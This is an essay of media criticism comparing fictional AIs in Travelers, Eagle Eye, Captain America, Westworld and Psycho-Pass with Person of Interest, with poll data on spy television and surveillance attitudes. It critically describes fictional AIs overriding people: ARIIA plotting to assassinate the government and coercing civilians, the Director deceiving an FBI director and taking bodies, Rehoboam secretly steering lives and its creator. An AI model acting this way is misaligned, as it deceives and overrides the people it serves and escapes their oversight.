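In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it*, from May 2025, Nolan says people talk to him about *Person of Interest* more than almost anything else he has done. He declined credit for predicting AI, because "the pieces of it were right there if you cared to look at them". He makes larger claims about AI than he did in the series' first publicity, calling it "the story of our time", and he thinks another sentient species is about to emerge.

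He also explained why he writes sympathetic machines. By 2006, when he began work on *Interstellar*, the treacherous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* had become a cliché, and audiences expected any shipboard AI to turn on the crew. So he made the film's robots loyal and brave, to "create a different emotional relationship". Semafor describes a similar change in the Machine, from sinister to vulnerable and even heroic.

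This suggests a more innocent origin for what MediaCommons criticises. Nolan may have made the Machine lovable to get away from a tired story about computers, not to reassure anyone about surveillance. But unlike the robots in *Interstellar*, the Machine is also a surveillance system that secretly listens to phone calls, so viewers' affection for it easily becomes tolerance of surveillance.

In a 2024 interview that Semafor quotes, Nolan said he was afraid of "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies" and expected AI's manipulation of public sentiment to be a disaster. Such manipulation is closer to Samaritan's work with search engines and newspapers than to a robot uprising. His fear of human misuse also fits the series, in which bad people are usually more dangerous than wrong predictions.

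Wicho (2026) reassessed the series in Spain fifteen years after its premiere, in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*. After losing track of the series when it was first on television, Wicho watched all of it on Netflix in the summer of 2026 and found it even more relevant than in 2011, citing Snowden, ChatGPT and the use of AI to choose targets in war. Wicho also notes a problem that discussions of privacy tend to skip, which is that government agents who receive a relevant number usually shoot the person, seemingly without regard for the right to a fair trial.

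### What is known about viewers

Zegart looked for a connection between spy fiction and public opinion by commissioning a national poll in August 2012 and another, of 1,000 Americans, in October 2013, four months after Snowden's disclosures began. People who watched more spy television viewed the NSA and harsh methods against terrorists more favourably. The table gives some of her results, including one from the Hoover Institution's *How Fake Spies Ruin Real Intelligence*.

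| Opinion | More frequent viewers of spy television | Less frequent viewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve of the NSA collecting phone and internet records | 44% | 29% |
| Believe the NSA is truthful about not listening to calls | 23% | 15% |
| Think waterboarding terrorists is right | 38% | 28% |
| Support assassinating known terrorists | 84% | 70% |

These gaps could exist because the programmes persuade people, or because people who already like spies choose to watch them. Zegart checked whether sex or party could explain the pattern. Men who often watched spy television still viewed the NSA more favourably than men who didn't, and the same was true among Democrats. That makes it less likely that the gaps arose only because frequent viewers included more men, for example, but it doesn't establish whether the viewing or the opinion came first. Her reported results also combine all spy television,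 and someone who watched *24* for its interrogations may have learned something quite different from someone who watched Finch agonise.

Her polls do suggest that *Person of Interest* could affect people without ever praising surveillance, because its viewers had to suppose nearly every week that giving up privacy works. When she asked about assassinating foreign leaders, which is illegal, 31% were willing to allow it if it was "necessary to combat terrorism". She was almost certain that fewer would have agreed without those words. YouGov (2025) also had people suppose that the sacrifice works, and found that 42% of Americans would give up personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, up from 35% in 2017.

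This is only a guess about the series. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez say that it works toward shaping social attitudes, but they analyse episodes and offer no data on viewers, and Zegart's polls don't cover it separately. Researchers could test the claim with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly assign people to watch the first episode, the later episode "Relevance" (in which Shaw's employers turn on her), or something unrelated, then ask everyone about surveillance a few weeks later. "Relevance" might well make people trust the government less. But if Grondin and Hogue are right about the series' weak point, both episodes should make people more confident that a machine could pick out the killers.

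## The Director in Travelers: an AI that rewrites history through human agents

The Director, an AI in the ruined future of *Travelers*, learns who is about to die by searching surviving records of the present day, whereas the Machine has to work it out. Because the Director doesn't have to guess strangers' intentions, it avoids the many false alarms that a real system for predicting murders would produce. But records can be wrong, and every change the Director makes to history puts more of them out of date.

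### How a mind reaches its host

To take over a host, the Director needs the exact time, elevation, latitude and longitude of that person just before death, which the series calls TELL. In *Stargate's Brad Wright*, a 2020 essay on the rules of his shows, Wright explains that such exact data exists only from the computer age onward, so nobody can go back and kill Hitler. The Director uses the coordinates to send a traveler's mind, which overwrites the host's. The traveler then avoids whatever was about to kill the host.

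The arrivals in the first episode show how little it can take to avoid a recorded death. Trevor, a high school athlete, gives up a fight he is losing. Philip, a student, drops his syringe while his roommate injects a fatal overdose. Marcy, an intellectually disabled woman, fights off her attackers, and Carly, a young mother, stands up to her baby's violent father. Grant MacLaren, an FBI agent who has been tracking the other four, becomes the host of their leader.

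If the coordinates are slightly off, the transfer fails, which Wright's writers called a misfire. In "Room 101", travelers take over a mother, father and son who are about to die in a car crash, but the transfer meant for the daughter, Charlotte, misfires. She survives as herself, living with strangers in the bodies of her parents and brother.

The records can also mislead the Director about what a host is like. Wright told The Televixen's *Travelers Creator and Showrunner Brad Wright Talks Casting and Storytelling* that the series grew out of the thought that social media is a permanent record, including the parts that aren't true. Marcy and her social worker, David, made up her online profile as an exercise. Researchers in the future believe it and send the team's doctor into a damaged brain, which later begins to fail. The traveler who takes over Philip's body wakes up addicted to heroin.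 In the third season, a traveler escapes from a burning car in the body of an undiscovered serial killer, and the people who stop to help see him vomit up a human eyeball, according to MetaFilter's *Travelers* (2018).

### The last half-minute

Wright says that "for ethical reasons" the Director took only people who were about to die, though the technology would have worked on others. The reasoning seems to be that such a host loses almost nothing. Evan Narcisse wrote in Gizmodo Australia that hosts usually lose half a minute of life, but he still called the practice a violation of the natural order.

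If each host loses only half a minute of life, the total loss is tiny. Paste's *TV Rewind* counts more than 4,000 travelers, and 4,000 half-minutes come to about 33 hours, in an effort to save billions of people. But if one host in a thousand would in fact have lived another 40 years, those four people alone would lose 160 years.

MacLaren may be one of them. He was due to die that night while pursuing a murderer, but the other travelers kill the murderer before their leader, who is to replace MacLaren, arrives. This apparently removes the cause of MacLaren's death, but the leader takes his body anyway.

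Grace Day, Trevor's school counsellor, is a clearer case, because she outlives her recorded death. Trevor likes her and doesn't want her to become a host. According to MetaFilter's *Travelers* (2016), he sedates her, takes her into a forest and keeps her away from anything that could record her position until her recorded time of death has passed. She then hits him with a rock, runs to her car and calls 911. The call reveals her location and her voice, and a programmer from the future, Traveler 0027, overwrites her as she drives away, although nothing else was about to kill her.

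This was the programmer's choice more than the Director's. She wanted that host and held up all transfers for four hours while she waited for Grace Day to reappear. Teams meant to prevent a train derailment in Germany and a terrorist attack in England couldn't arrive, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 8* (2018), a fan site's recap. The programmer, who now goes by Grace, later stands trial for conspiring against the Director and interrupting the Grand Plan, its programme of changes to history. Trevor testifies that he hadn't wanted the original Grace to die, but the judges want to know who caused the delay.

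The Director also lets people die when it has no use for their bodies. In "Aleksander", a messenger cancels an arrival, and Philip begs the team to save the man who would have been the host. According to MetaFilter, he fails to persuade them.

If the Director had done nothing, a host would have lived another half-minute, but if somebody had used the same knowledge to warn him, he might have lived another 50 years. Trevor's host only needed to stop fighting to survive. The Director could reply that a warning saves one person, while a traveler in the same body may save thousands. That is often true in the story, but it would be just as good a reason to take useful bodies from people who weren't about to die.

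### Orders through other people's mouths

The Director usually gives its orders by speaking through someone near the team. It can use a child briefly without killing the child, but an adult used this way dies. In "Protocol 6", a girl selling cookies at MacLaren's house warns him that the team will be punished if it contacts other teams again (Mike's Film Talk, 2017). In "Hall", a man dying after a shootout gives MacLaren the coordinates of a team that needs help, according to MetaFilter.

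The child messengers haven't volunteered, and the argument about the last half-minute doesn't apply to them because they aren't about to die. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 10* (2018) points out that the children walk into traffic or strange neighbourhoods with no control over their bodies. The Director then leaves them there, disoriented.

The third-season episode "Naomi" shows the danger. Naomi is on a school trip to a nuclear power plant when a cyberattack threatens to cause a disaster. The travelers sent to prevent it are delayed, so the Director puts a program into her brain that lets her break into the control system and restart it. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 5* (2018) says that tens of thousands would otherwise have died. Afterwards, Naomi has a seizure, and the program stays in her brain.

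The Director designed this messenger program to learn because it had to solve problems, while an ordinary messenger program only recites a message. It kept learning. When the team tries to remove it with nanites (microscopic machines), it takes control of 32% of the nanites within an hour, according to Travelers Wiki. It eventually moves into Trevor, and the Director extracts it.

With so many lives at stake, using Naomi for a few minutes might be defensible. Most people would forgive a stranger who grabbed a child's hand and pressed it on an alarm button if that was the only way to raise the alarm. But the Director was also experimenting on her, since it didn't know whether it could get the program out again. The routine messages are harder to excuse, since the Director can also send texts, as it does to Trevor at the end of the first season. In a reply to a reader, Metawitches' *Travelers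 Season 2 Episode 7* (2018) raises the question of why it doesn't do that more often.

### What the agents agree to

Wright's writers spent a week on the rules of the series and called the main ones protocols. Wright says the characters then broke all of them over 34 episodes.

| Protocol | What it requires | An example of what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mission comes first | The Director orders Trevor to carry out a bombing when an activist backs out |
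| 2 | Protect your cover, and don't profit from knowing the future | Philip's lottery and racing wins, which pay the team's way, break the rule |
| 3 | Don't kill or save anyone without orders | Philip covers a wall with the names of people he must let die |
| 4 | Don't have children | MacLaren breaks the rule when his host's wife, Kat, becomes pregnant |
| 5 | Without orders, keep up the host's life | Kat lives with a stranger she believes is her husband |
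| 6 | Don't contact other teams without orders, except in an extreme emergency | Teams can't compare what the Director has told them |

The travelers at least know that they serve the Director and have chosen to do so, whereas many of the Machine's helpers in *Person of Interest* don't know that it exists. Before what they expect to be their last mission, the travelers recite a vow to undo their ancestors' errors "at peril of our own birth", as Paste quotes it. They mean this literally, because if they prevent the disaster, their parents may never meet.

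Travelers know that the Director rules them, but they don't know its plan. Grace says at her trial that she wrote Protocol 2, and that if teams heard about every change to the future, completion rates would "drop exponentially" because travelers would be too afraid of harming the people they had left behind. That is a practical reason to keep them ignorant, but it also means that their original consent covers a good deal they would refuse if asked.

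Travelers can't resign either. In "Donner", a traveler whose mission has failed tries to tell the authorities about the programme. He finds that everyone at the hearing is a traveler, and they convict him of treason. A new traveler overwrites him and has to serve his prison sentence. Volunteer soldiers can also be punished for desertion, so this doesn't make the travelers' promise worthless, but soldiers usually have an end date for their service.

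Philip tests the rules in "Aleksander" by inventing an order for the team to rescue a kidnapped boy. The Director exposes the lie by speaking through the boy. It orders the team to leave him to die, as Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 3* (2018) recalls, and MacLaren is ready to obey. Philip draws a gun and refuses, and the boy lives. Two seasons later, the Director sends MacLaren to kill the same boy, who has grown disturbed and is going to do terrible things. This future seems to justify the original order until MacLaren's good influence on the boy changes it. The Director, which had not known that kindness might be enough, cancels the killing.

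The Director can also respect an agent's wishes. In "Trevor", the engineer Trevor has a brain disorder that keeps freezing him in place, and he is one of the few travelers who get to talk to the Director directly. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 7* (2018) describes the others pressing up to the window to watch. Trevor agrees to let another traveler overwrite him in about 36 hours. His friends turn off the lights and cameras so that the Director can't find him, and treat him against his will. When the power comes back on, the Director lets him live. Trevor is angry with his friends, who paid less attention to his decision than the Director did.

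Grace gets worse treatment. Her trial turns out to be a trap for one of the three judges, who is a traitor. The Director had always thought she was very unlikely to be guilty, but it lets her suffer a public conviction because she might have given the trap away. Afterwards it privately thanks her for saving its life and says it had hoped she would understand.

Grace had done something similar to Marcy. When Marcy's host brain was failing, Grace overwrote Marcy's mind with an earlier copy of it, before Marcy had agreed. The restored Marcy had no memories of her time in the present, including her love affair with David. Grace had also used the transfer to send a reset code to the Director. At the trial, Grace says that Marcy would have died, and Marcy answers, "That would have been my choice to make."

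### Nine attempts in "17 Minutes"

The Director can send a traveler only to a time after the most recent arrival, which limits how often it can correct a mistake. Wright invented this rule during the pitch to Netflix, when someone asked why the travelers couldn't keep retrying an event until it went well. Without it, events in the series would matter little because the Director could undo any death.

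In the second-season episode "17 Minutes", the Director comes as close to retrying as the rule allows. MacLaren's team goes to a remote lake to collect a meteorite. It contains an element that, once Robert Frasier finds it in 2068, makes the Director and the transfer of minds possible. Divers with machine guns come out of the water and kill the whole team. The Director invokes Protocol Alpha, which covers threats to its own existence, and sends a traveler into Carrie, a skydiver who is about to die in a mid-air collision with her brother Wayne. She has 17 minutes to reach the lake. The table follows the account in MetaFilter's *Travelers* (2017); Metawitches lists one fewer attempt.

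| Traveler | Host | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | Carrie | Takes a friend's car, is wounded by a guard and reaches the lake moments too late |
| 5002 | Carrie | Hits Wayne in mid-air, then opens a pickup truck and a dog attacks her |
| 5003 | Carrie | Opens Wayne's parachute, lures the dog out with a sandwich and reaches the lake, but the divers still kill the team |
| 5004 | Carrie | Lands, staggers and collapses |
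| 5005 | Carrie | Can't stand up, and dies beside her friend |
| 5006 | Carrie | Dies in the air |
| 5007 | Carrie | Appears only as a failure on the Director's screen |
| 5008 | Wayne | Rides a motorcycle most of the way and is shot before he can warn the team |
| 5009 | A truck driver | Joins the fight while Wayne shouts a warning, and the team survives |

The Director learns from each attempt. Traveler 5003 knows there is a knife in the pickup because a camera recorded it the time before. But each arrival has to be later than the last, so Carrie is closer to the ground and has less time, and the repeated transfers are wearing out her body. By the fifth attempt the Director has learned a great deal about how to reach the lake, but its host can't stand up. Unlike the Machine, which tests its plans in simulations, the Director has to test them on people, and it loses seven of the nine travelers.

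The easiest solution would have been to warn MacLaren that morning, when he and Carrie were filling their cars at the same petrol station. But Carrie couldn't be a host yet because she wasn't about to die, and Metawitches notes that using her as a messenger would have killed her. Once 5001 has arrived, the Director can no longer reach that morning anyway. If that is why it waits until she jumps, the rule about hosts makes the Director's task harder here and is more than a comforting story.

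The truck driver's case makes the rule look much weaker. According to Microsoft's episode listing, only two candidates were in range, presumably the two skydivers. In the early attempts, the driver goes past unharmed. Then Wayne's ride brings the guard after him, the truck gets in the way, and the guard shoots the driver. The Director has caused the death that makes the driver eligible. It can use this death because the records now place it close to the lake and after Wayne's arrival.

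The Director probably didn't plan this, but the rule wouldn't stop it from doing so. A similar suspicion arises in the third season when Jeff, the violent father of Carly's baby, becomes a host during an armed confrontation with her. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3* says the traveler in Jeff's body accuses Carly of forcing the Director to either take Jeff or let them both die. He knows little about their history, so the charge may be unfair. Still, a traveler could get rid of an enemy by putting him in mortal danger so that the Director makes him a host.

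Viewers also noticed a paradox that the episode doesn't resolve. If the Director lost its meteorite because of the ambush, it shouldn't have existed to send anyone. One MetaFilter commenter suggested that changes take time to reach the future, and another that the loss wasn't quite bad enough to prevent the Director from existing.

### A history nobody can compare

Someone whose train doesn't derail because a traveler was there has an ordinary journey, whereas a woman whom Reese rescues has at least seen a stranger with a gun. No leak or investigation in the present could show what the Director prevented, because the evidence, such as a newspaper report of the crash, existed only in the history that the Director changed.

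Even the agents lose track of how history has changed. Philip has memorised the old history, including race results and deaths, but by the middle of the second season he is wrong about 90% of the time. As the Director changes more of history, the original record becomes less useful for judging whether it is making things better. Historians like Philip receive secret updates from the Director.

The people the travelers deceive can sometimes tell that something is wrong. Kat knows her husband, MacLaren, well and correctly suspects that he has changed. For more than two seasons, the team treats her suspicion as a problem to manage. In "Bishop", she follows him onto a plane and survives when it crashes. The team then erases her memory of that day and makes it look as though she had drunk too much. MacLaren later falsely tells her that she chose to take the memory drug. She eventually throws him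 out because he is no longer the man she first met.

The Director also uses its powers to influence public opinion. In "Yates", after the existence of travelers has become public, a television host stirs up hatred of them. In the original history someone murders him, but a traveler takes over his body first and, speaking as him, apologises to his audience for having manipulated them. This deceives his viewers, who think he has changed his mind when the Director has replaced him with someone else. If he had been murdered, they would at least have known that he never retracted his views. The apology may still do good, and the man would have died anyway.

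FBI Director Stevenson is deceived in a different way. When his daughter was dying of cancer, a voice spoke through her, offering to save her life in return for a "day of reckoning". She recovered, and he thought he had made a bargain with God. Years later, when he is about to order the capture of MacLaren's team, the Director reveals that the voice was its own. Mind Matters' *Travelers Portrays AI As A Benevolent God* (2019), a review from a religious point of view, calls this worship of AI and objects to the suggestion that the machine was the real god all along. The scene is less flattering to the Director than the review suggests. Healing the child was an act of guardianship, but the Director hid its identity to get the bargain and then used the father's gratitude to control a government agency.

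### The Faction's case against rule by a machine

People in the future know that the Director governs them, so they can organise against it, and some do. Wright says the travelers' changes to the past produced a rival group, the Faction, which prefers human decisions to an AI's. Gizmodo's *Travelers Reminds Us to Never Trust Anybody Who Shows Up from the Future* says its members want humans to govern their own destiny. According to TV Tropes, they also think the Grand Plan has failed and that people could do better.

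Some evidence supports the second complaint. In the first season the travelers deflect Helios, an asteroid whose impact led to their dark future, but new arrivals keep reporting that life there is as bad or worse. In the finale, MacLaren concedes that the programme hasn't improved humanity's chances. People might have died out without the Director, so this doesn't prove that it made things worse. But the Director's claim to rule rests on its results, and it has few to show after thousands of missions.

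Their first complaint is about who should decide, and it would apply even if the Director were doing well. Grace answers that the Director doesn't decide alone. "The Director needs programmers, people to collaborate," she says, as quoted in Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3* (2019). That is true of her, but she is one of the few people who can understand its code, and the Director was willing to put even her on trial as bait.

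The Faction's conduct is far worse. While the Director is out of action, its members alter the formula for an antiviral treatment so that it spreads a deadlier disease, hoping to save the future by killing two billion people. They overwrite guests at a party who were in no danger of dying. In the third season, they set off nuclear bombs in London, Shanghai and Moscow to destroy the travelers' archives. Although they object to a machine making choices for humanity, they also make choices for people in the present without giving them a vote.

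In the finale, MacLaren suggests that his team carry on without orders, and a fellow traveler, Boyd, says that inventing their own missions would make them "no different than the Faction". Her remark is honest but a little alarming, because she doesn't object to killing or deceiving people in the present as such and thinks it is legitimate when the Director has approved it. Metawitches thinks the line between the good and bad travelers is blurred on purpose in the third season, and agrees with Stevenson's reluctance to trust either, since to him both are strangers from the future who take people's bodies.

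### Traveler 001

Traveler 001, the first person the Director sends, is also the first to disobey it. He is due to arrive in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, confirm by email that the transfer worked, and die minutes later when the tower falls. The Director chose the place because nobody who arrived there would live long enough to change history. But the intended host leaves the room, so 001 arrives instead in Vincent Ingram, who works on the building's computers (and is unrelated to Finch's partner of the same surname in *Person of Interest*). The message fails to send, and 001 decides he would rather live.

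He had agreed to die, but people can change their minds, and the Director's plan didn't allow for that, so it is hard to blame him for running. His later actions are harder to forgive. He uses his knowledge of the future to get rich, has travelers killed to avoid being found, and tricks a mentally ill colleague into building a machine to move minds between bodies. He tests it on patients, including a nurse named Marcy Warton, and the damage causes the disability she has when the team's doctor takes over her body. He also erases her records. Wright admitted to The Televixen that this was "a bit of coincidence".

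At the end of the second season, 001 moves into his therapist, Katrina Perrow, and lets the Director overwrite the body he left. By the finale he is inside Jeff. He tells Marcy that the Director killed his wife by using her as a messenger, and that people gave up the right to complain when they decided "to put our fate in the hands of a machine".

His grief seems real, and he is right that the Director treats some people as equipment. But he treats Perrow and Jeff the same way, and he isn't trying to save anyone. He wants the code in Marcy's brain that would give him access to the Director. She kills herself to keep it from him, and he uploads his mind to the internet instead, where he can wait for the future. Den of Geek's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* suggests he may then have led the Faction from there, which would mean the movement against rule by a machine was serving an artificial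 dictator.

### Abandoning the timeline

After the nuclear attacks, David dies of radiation poisoning after disarming a fourth bomb. Marcy hopes the Director will send doctors, but it uses his last breath only to say "Protocol Omega", meaning it will stop intervening in this version of history and the travelers are free to live as they like. MacLaren tells Stevenson that this could mean they have succeeded. Joanne Yates, MacLaren's FBI partner, adds that it could also mean nothing can save the future, and MacLaren agrees. Success seems unlikely, because Russia and China blame the United States for the bombs and are about to retaliate.

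Trevor guesses that the Director has given up on millions of timelines before. If abandoned timelines continue, the people in them have to live with whatever the Director did there, including the enemies it made, without its help. If starting again erases those timelines, the people in them lose everything. The Director doesn't ask anyone which they would prefer, and most of them don't know it was ever trying to help.

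MacLaren doesn't accept the decision. He uses 001's machine to send his mind back to 2001, into the body of the younger Grant MacLaren, on the day the real Grant was going to meet Kat. This breaks the rule about arrivals, since no traveler had gone back that far. Wright concedes this and says the writers had "a really good reason". According to Den of Geek, some fans avoid the problem by supposing that all three seasons were a simulation run by the Director.

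MacLaren also breaks the rule about hosts more flagrantly than the Director ever does on screen, because he takes over the younger Grant about 17 years before Grant would have died. He is trying to prevent a nuclear war, about as good a reason as anyone could have, but the Faction would have claimed an equally good reason for its plague.

He meets Kat and tells her to give her boyfriend another chance, rather than starting a relationship with her himself. Den of Geek treats this as making amends for the life he took from her. The act is generous, but he is still deciding her marriage for her, using things she can't know. He then gives a young scientist a written warning about Helios, goes to the World Trade Center on 11 September and emails the Director: "Traveler program will fail. Do not send 001."

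The Director receives the email and starts version two of the programme. The email blames the failure on the one agent who ran away. It doesn't mention Kat, Naomi, Grace Day or the Faction, which the Director's own changes had created.

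## Other screen AIs that protect or steer people in secret

In *Travelers*, the Director hides from people in the present, but everyone in its own time knows that it rules. AIs in other films and series are also only partly secret. The public may know that an AI exists, or even love it, without knowing what it does with its forecasts or what it is made of.

| Work | What the public knows | What it doesn't know |
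|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | That a computer controls the missiles, and later that it rules the world | Very little |
| *Eagle Eye* (2008) | Nothing | That the Pentagon's computer, ARIIA, exists and plans to kill the government |
| *Psycho-Pass* (2012–2013) | That the Sibyl System judges everyone | That it consists of human brains, some of them murderers' |
| *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) | That an agency called SHIELD protects them | That its Project Insight will kill people for what they might do |
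| *Westworld*, third season (2020) | That a company called Incite owns a powerful computer, Rehoboam | That Rehoboam decides what sort of life each person may have |
| *Mrs. Davis* (2023) | That an app gives them advice and errands | What it is for |

### Secret defenders: ARIIA and Project Insight

ARIIA, an intelligence-gathering AI that the Pentagon is still testing, recommends calling off a military operation in Balochistan. The government goes ahead anyway, the operation goes wrong, and American citizens die as a result. ARIIA concludes that it must remove the executive branch to prevent more bloodshed. It plans to blow up the president and his successors at the State of the Union address, sparing only the defence secretary, George Callister, who had agreed with its advice.

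ARIIA recruits people by phone. Jerry Shaw, who works in a copy shop, finds a large sum in his bank account and bomb-making materials in his flat, and a woman's voice warns him that the FBI is on its way. The same voice tells Rachel Holloman, a single mother, to obey or lose her son, who is on a train to Washington. ARIIA steers them both across the country by controlling traffic lights, cranes and power lines. A gem cutter sets an explosive crystal in a necklace for Rachel to wear, and another man hides its trigger in her son's trumpet. Hardly anyone involved understands more than one step of the plan. The typists who restored the Machine's memory in *Person of Interest* didn't understand their work either, but they were free to quit.

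ARIIA quotes the Declaration of Independence on the right of the people to alter or abolish a destructive government, but it acts without consulting the people who hold that right. It has a real complaint, since a president ignored a correct warning and citizens died. Voters could have punished him if the warning had been public, but ARIIA was top secret. Its remedy is also secret, and takes the choice of president away from voters.

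Jerry's identical twin, Ethan, an Air Force officer who monitored ARIIA, temporarily stopped the plan by locking it with his own biometric data. ARIIA arranged the car crash that killed him, and it needs Jerry to open the lock. Jerry matters to the AI mainly for his body, like a host in *Travelers*.

The idea for the film came from Steven Spielberg, who had been reading Isaac Asimov's story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958). Asimov's computer, Multivac, predicts crimes from what it knows about every citizen. Tired of carrying everyone's troubles, it sends a boy on an errand that would destroy it, without him understanding what he is doing. ARIIA manipulates people in much the same way, but to get more power.

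Project Insight is closer to what a government might propose. SHIELD, the security agency in the Marvel films, has built three satellite-guided flying aircraft carriers that can find and shoot people anywhere. SHIELD's director, Nick Fury, believes the carriers will stop threats before anything happens. An algorithm chooses the targets from their bank records, medical histories, emails, votes and school test scores. Arnim Zola, a scientist whose mind survives in a roomful of old computers, wrote the algorithm. He works for Hydra, a fascist organisation that has infiltrated SHIELD. Hydra's list includes a television presenter in Cairo and a high school pupil in Iowa, because they might oppose it in future.

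Turning the defence into a purge requires changing only the definition of a threat. The carriers, satellites and records stay the same. Finch sealed the Machine's code to prevent this kind of change. Alexander Pierce, who leads the conspiracy, defends the purge by saying that killing 20 million people, about one in 350, will bring order to seven billion.

Pierce also asks an official whether he would flick a switch to save his daughters from execution. The man answers, "Not if it was your switch." This is a good reply to Jonathan Nolan's remark that a surveillance machine could be good in the right hands, because the official has no objection to saving his daughters, only to Pierce holding the switch for everybody.

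Captain America, Steve Rogers, then tells SHIELD's staff over the loudspeakers what the carriers are for. A frightened technician refuses to launch them, even with a gun to his head. Someone else launches them, and Rogers's team has to reprogram the carriers to shoot each other down. The technician refused within minutes of learning the truth, which explains why Hydra had kept it from him.

### Rehoboam and the lives it closes off

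Jonathan Nolan returned to the subject of secret prediction in *Westworld*, the HBO series he created with Lisa Joy. Its first two seasons take place mostly in a theme park where rich visitors mistreat lifelike robots, whose lives follow scripted loops. In the third season, a robot named Dolores reaches the outside world and finds that people live in loops too. In The Playlist's *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3*, Nolan said a big theme would be "algorithmic determinism", roughly the idea that software's forecasts come to determine what people can do.

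Engerraund Serac and his brother Jean Mi built Rehoboam after seeing a nuclear explosion destroy Paris when they were boys. They taught it to predict financial markets and then human lives, using personal data that Incite had collected. According to *Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021), Serac thinks humanity has stumbled from one catastrophe to the next and boasts that history now has an author. Incite's chief executive takes a friendlier tone in a commercial quoted in Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3*, promising that "The future is powered by you." Rehoboam, a huge sphere, stands in the company's lobby in full view of visitors.

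Dolores shows a construction worker named Caleb what Rehoboam does. It has predicted that he will kill himself within about ten years, so he can't get a better job. Elite Daily's *How Are Caleb & Dolores Connected on Westworld?* quotes his file: "Marriage not recommended. Children not approved." He had assumed that he was unlucky, or that employers didn't think much of him.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 men with Caleb's history would kill themselves if Rehoboam left them alone, and that 60 would if they lost any chance of a good job or a family. If Rehoboam predicts 60 suicides and then closes off those chances, its forecast will match the death records exactly, even though it caused 40 of those deaths. Reese, by contrast, tries to prevent what the Machine predicts, so its forecasts turn out false when he succeeds.

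Rehoboam foresees Caleb's suicide and treats him as a bad investment, whereas a guardian could have found him a doctor. Its protection becomes control because it is protecting a plan for humanity and sacrifices Caleb for it.

Serac calls people who don't fit the plan outliers and sends them to a hidden centre that alters their memories and personalities. He puts those who don't respond into cold storage. He also locks up his own brother, who is an outlier. Caleb turns out to be one of the programme's successes. After his treatment he caught other outliers for money, through a phone app for criminal jobs, and then forgot that as well. Opinio Juris' *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* (2021), which considers the series in terms of human rights, notes that people may lose their liberty simply because their data marks them as high risk.

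Barría-Rodríguez describes Serac's outlook as radical paternalism, since it assumes that people never become capable of running their own lives. He compares it with Thomas Hobbes's political theory, in which people owe obedience in return for protection. The comparison fits Serac's fear of chaos, but Hobbes's subjects know that they have a sovereign, while Caleb can't decide whether the protection is worth the obedience because he doesn't know he is obeying anyone. Barría-Rodríguez stresses that Rehoboam works in secret, and likens it to policies that nudge people towards goals they haven't heard of.

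It isn't clear that Rehoboam delivers the protection either. Barría-Rodríguez lists poverty and conflict among the things Serac means to eradicate. The critical essay *Deus Ex* (2020) points out that after decades of guidance by a single AI, the world still has wars, rampant inequality and people without healthcare. It suggests a reason the series never gives, that an unequal society may be easier to control and that wars use up violent young men with few prospects. If so, Rehoboam keeps order without preventing the misery that Serac means to end.

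The same essay points out an inconsistency in how Rehoboam sorts people. Rehoboam is supposed to keep risky people out of good careers, yet one psychiatrist's profile gives her a high likelihood of abusing prescription drugs and sleeping with her patients. Nobody explains how she got into medical school. Perhaps the forecast changed after she qualified, but that would mean Rehoboam has been making lifelong decisions about people based on forecasts that later change.

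Dolores has everyone sent the file Rehoboam keeps on them, and riots follow. This is the largest disclosure in any of these stories, but the riots don't reliably show what people think once they know. *Deus Ex* points out that Dolores had secretly funded much of the violence as cover for her attack on Rehoboam, so the public's response is rigged, as it is at Vigilance's trial in *Person of Interest*. Barría-Rodríguez argues that the productive half of humanity received no bad news, so the revolution begins with the losers. *Deus Ex* also says the series should have shown somebody opening a flattering file, because viewers could then ask whether sorting by forecast is any less fair than sorting by wealth or skin colour.

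In the finale, Serac, who built Rehoboam to control everyone, turns out to be repeating words that it feeds him through an earpiece. Dolores has arranged for Caleb to gain command of Rehoboam, and he orders it to erase itself even though it forecasts that humanity will die out within decades without its guidance. *Deus Ex* calls the dilemma facile because the season has done so little to make either safety or freedom feel real. Caleb's decision also poses a political problem because, although he has good reason to hate Rehoboam, he is one man deciding for the whole species, as Serac was.

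### Rulers with a secret inside: Sibyl and Mrs. Davis

The Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, written mainly by Gen Urobuchi, is set in 2113. Street scanners measure everybody's mental state, and the Sibyl System turns the result into a number called the Crime Coefficient. If a person's number is above 100, the police may arrest or kill them. Police guns, called Dominators, take their own reading and fire only if Sibyl approves. Sibyl also decides which jobs people are suited to. Trapero-Llobera contrasts Sibyl, which Japan's citizens acknowledge, with the secret Machine in *Person of Interest*.

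The first episode shows the problem with the coefficient. A man kidnaps and rapes a woman, and her terror pushes her coefficient so high that a police officer, Shinya Kogami, tries to shoot her. His new superior, Akane Tsunemori, paralyses him with her own gun and calms the woman by talking to her. The scanner had detected real distress, but the crime against her had caused it. Trapero-Llobera observes that Sibyl's rules make no allowance for stress and so leave little room for anyone to recover.

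Sibyl also fails to detect some criminals. When Shogo Makishima murders Akane's friend in front of her, Akane's gun won't fire at him because his coefficient stays low. He later supplies criminals with helmets that copy the readings of innocent bystanders. The crowds around these criminals have relied on scanners for so long that a man can kill a woman in public before anybody raises an alarm.

Citizens don't know that Sibyl is a network of human brains, taken from people like Makishima whom its scanners can't recognise as criminals. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* entry, the official reasoning is that their sociopathy helps offset the system's weaknesses. Sibyl invites Makishima to join the network, but he refuses.

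Sibyl's members have the advantage that pity and anger can't sway them, but they judge everybody by a number that doesn't work on themselves, and at least one of them was a serial killer. Someone Sibyl has condemned might well want to object on these grounds, but can't because Sibyl's makeup is secret. *Mindless happiness* (Cervelli, 2021) argues that the promised security depends on citizens uncritically accepting the roles Sibyl gives them. Sibyl's public rule therefore depends on this secrecy, since people would probably think harder about a verdict if they knew who had reached it.

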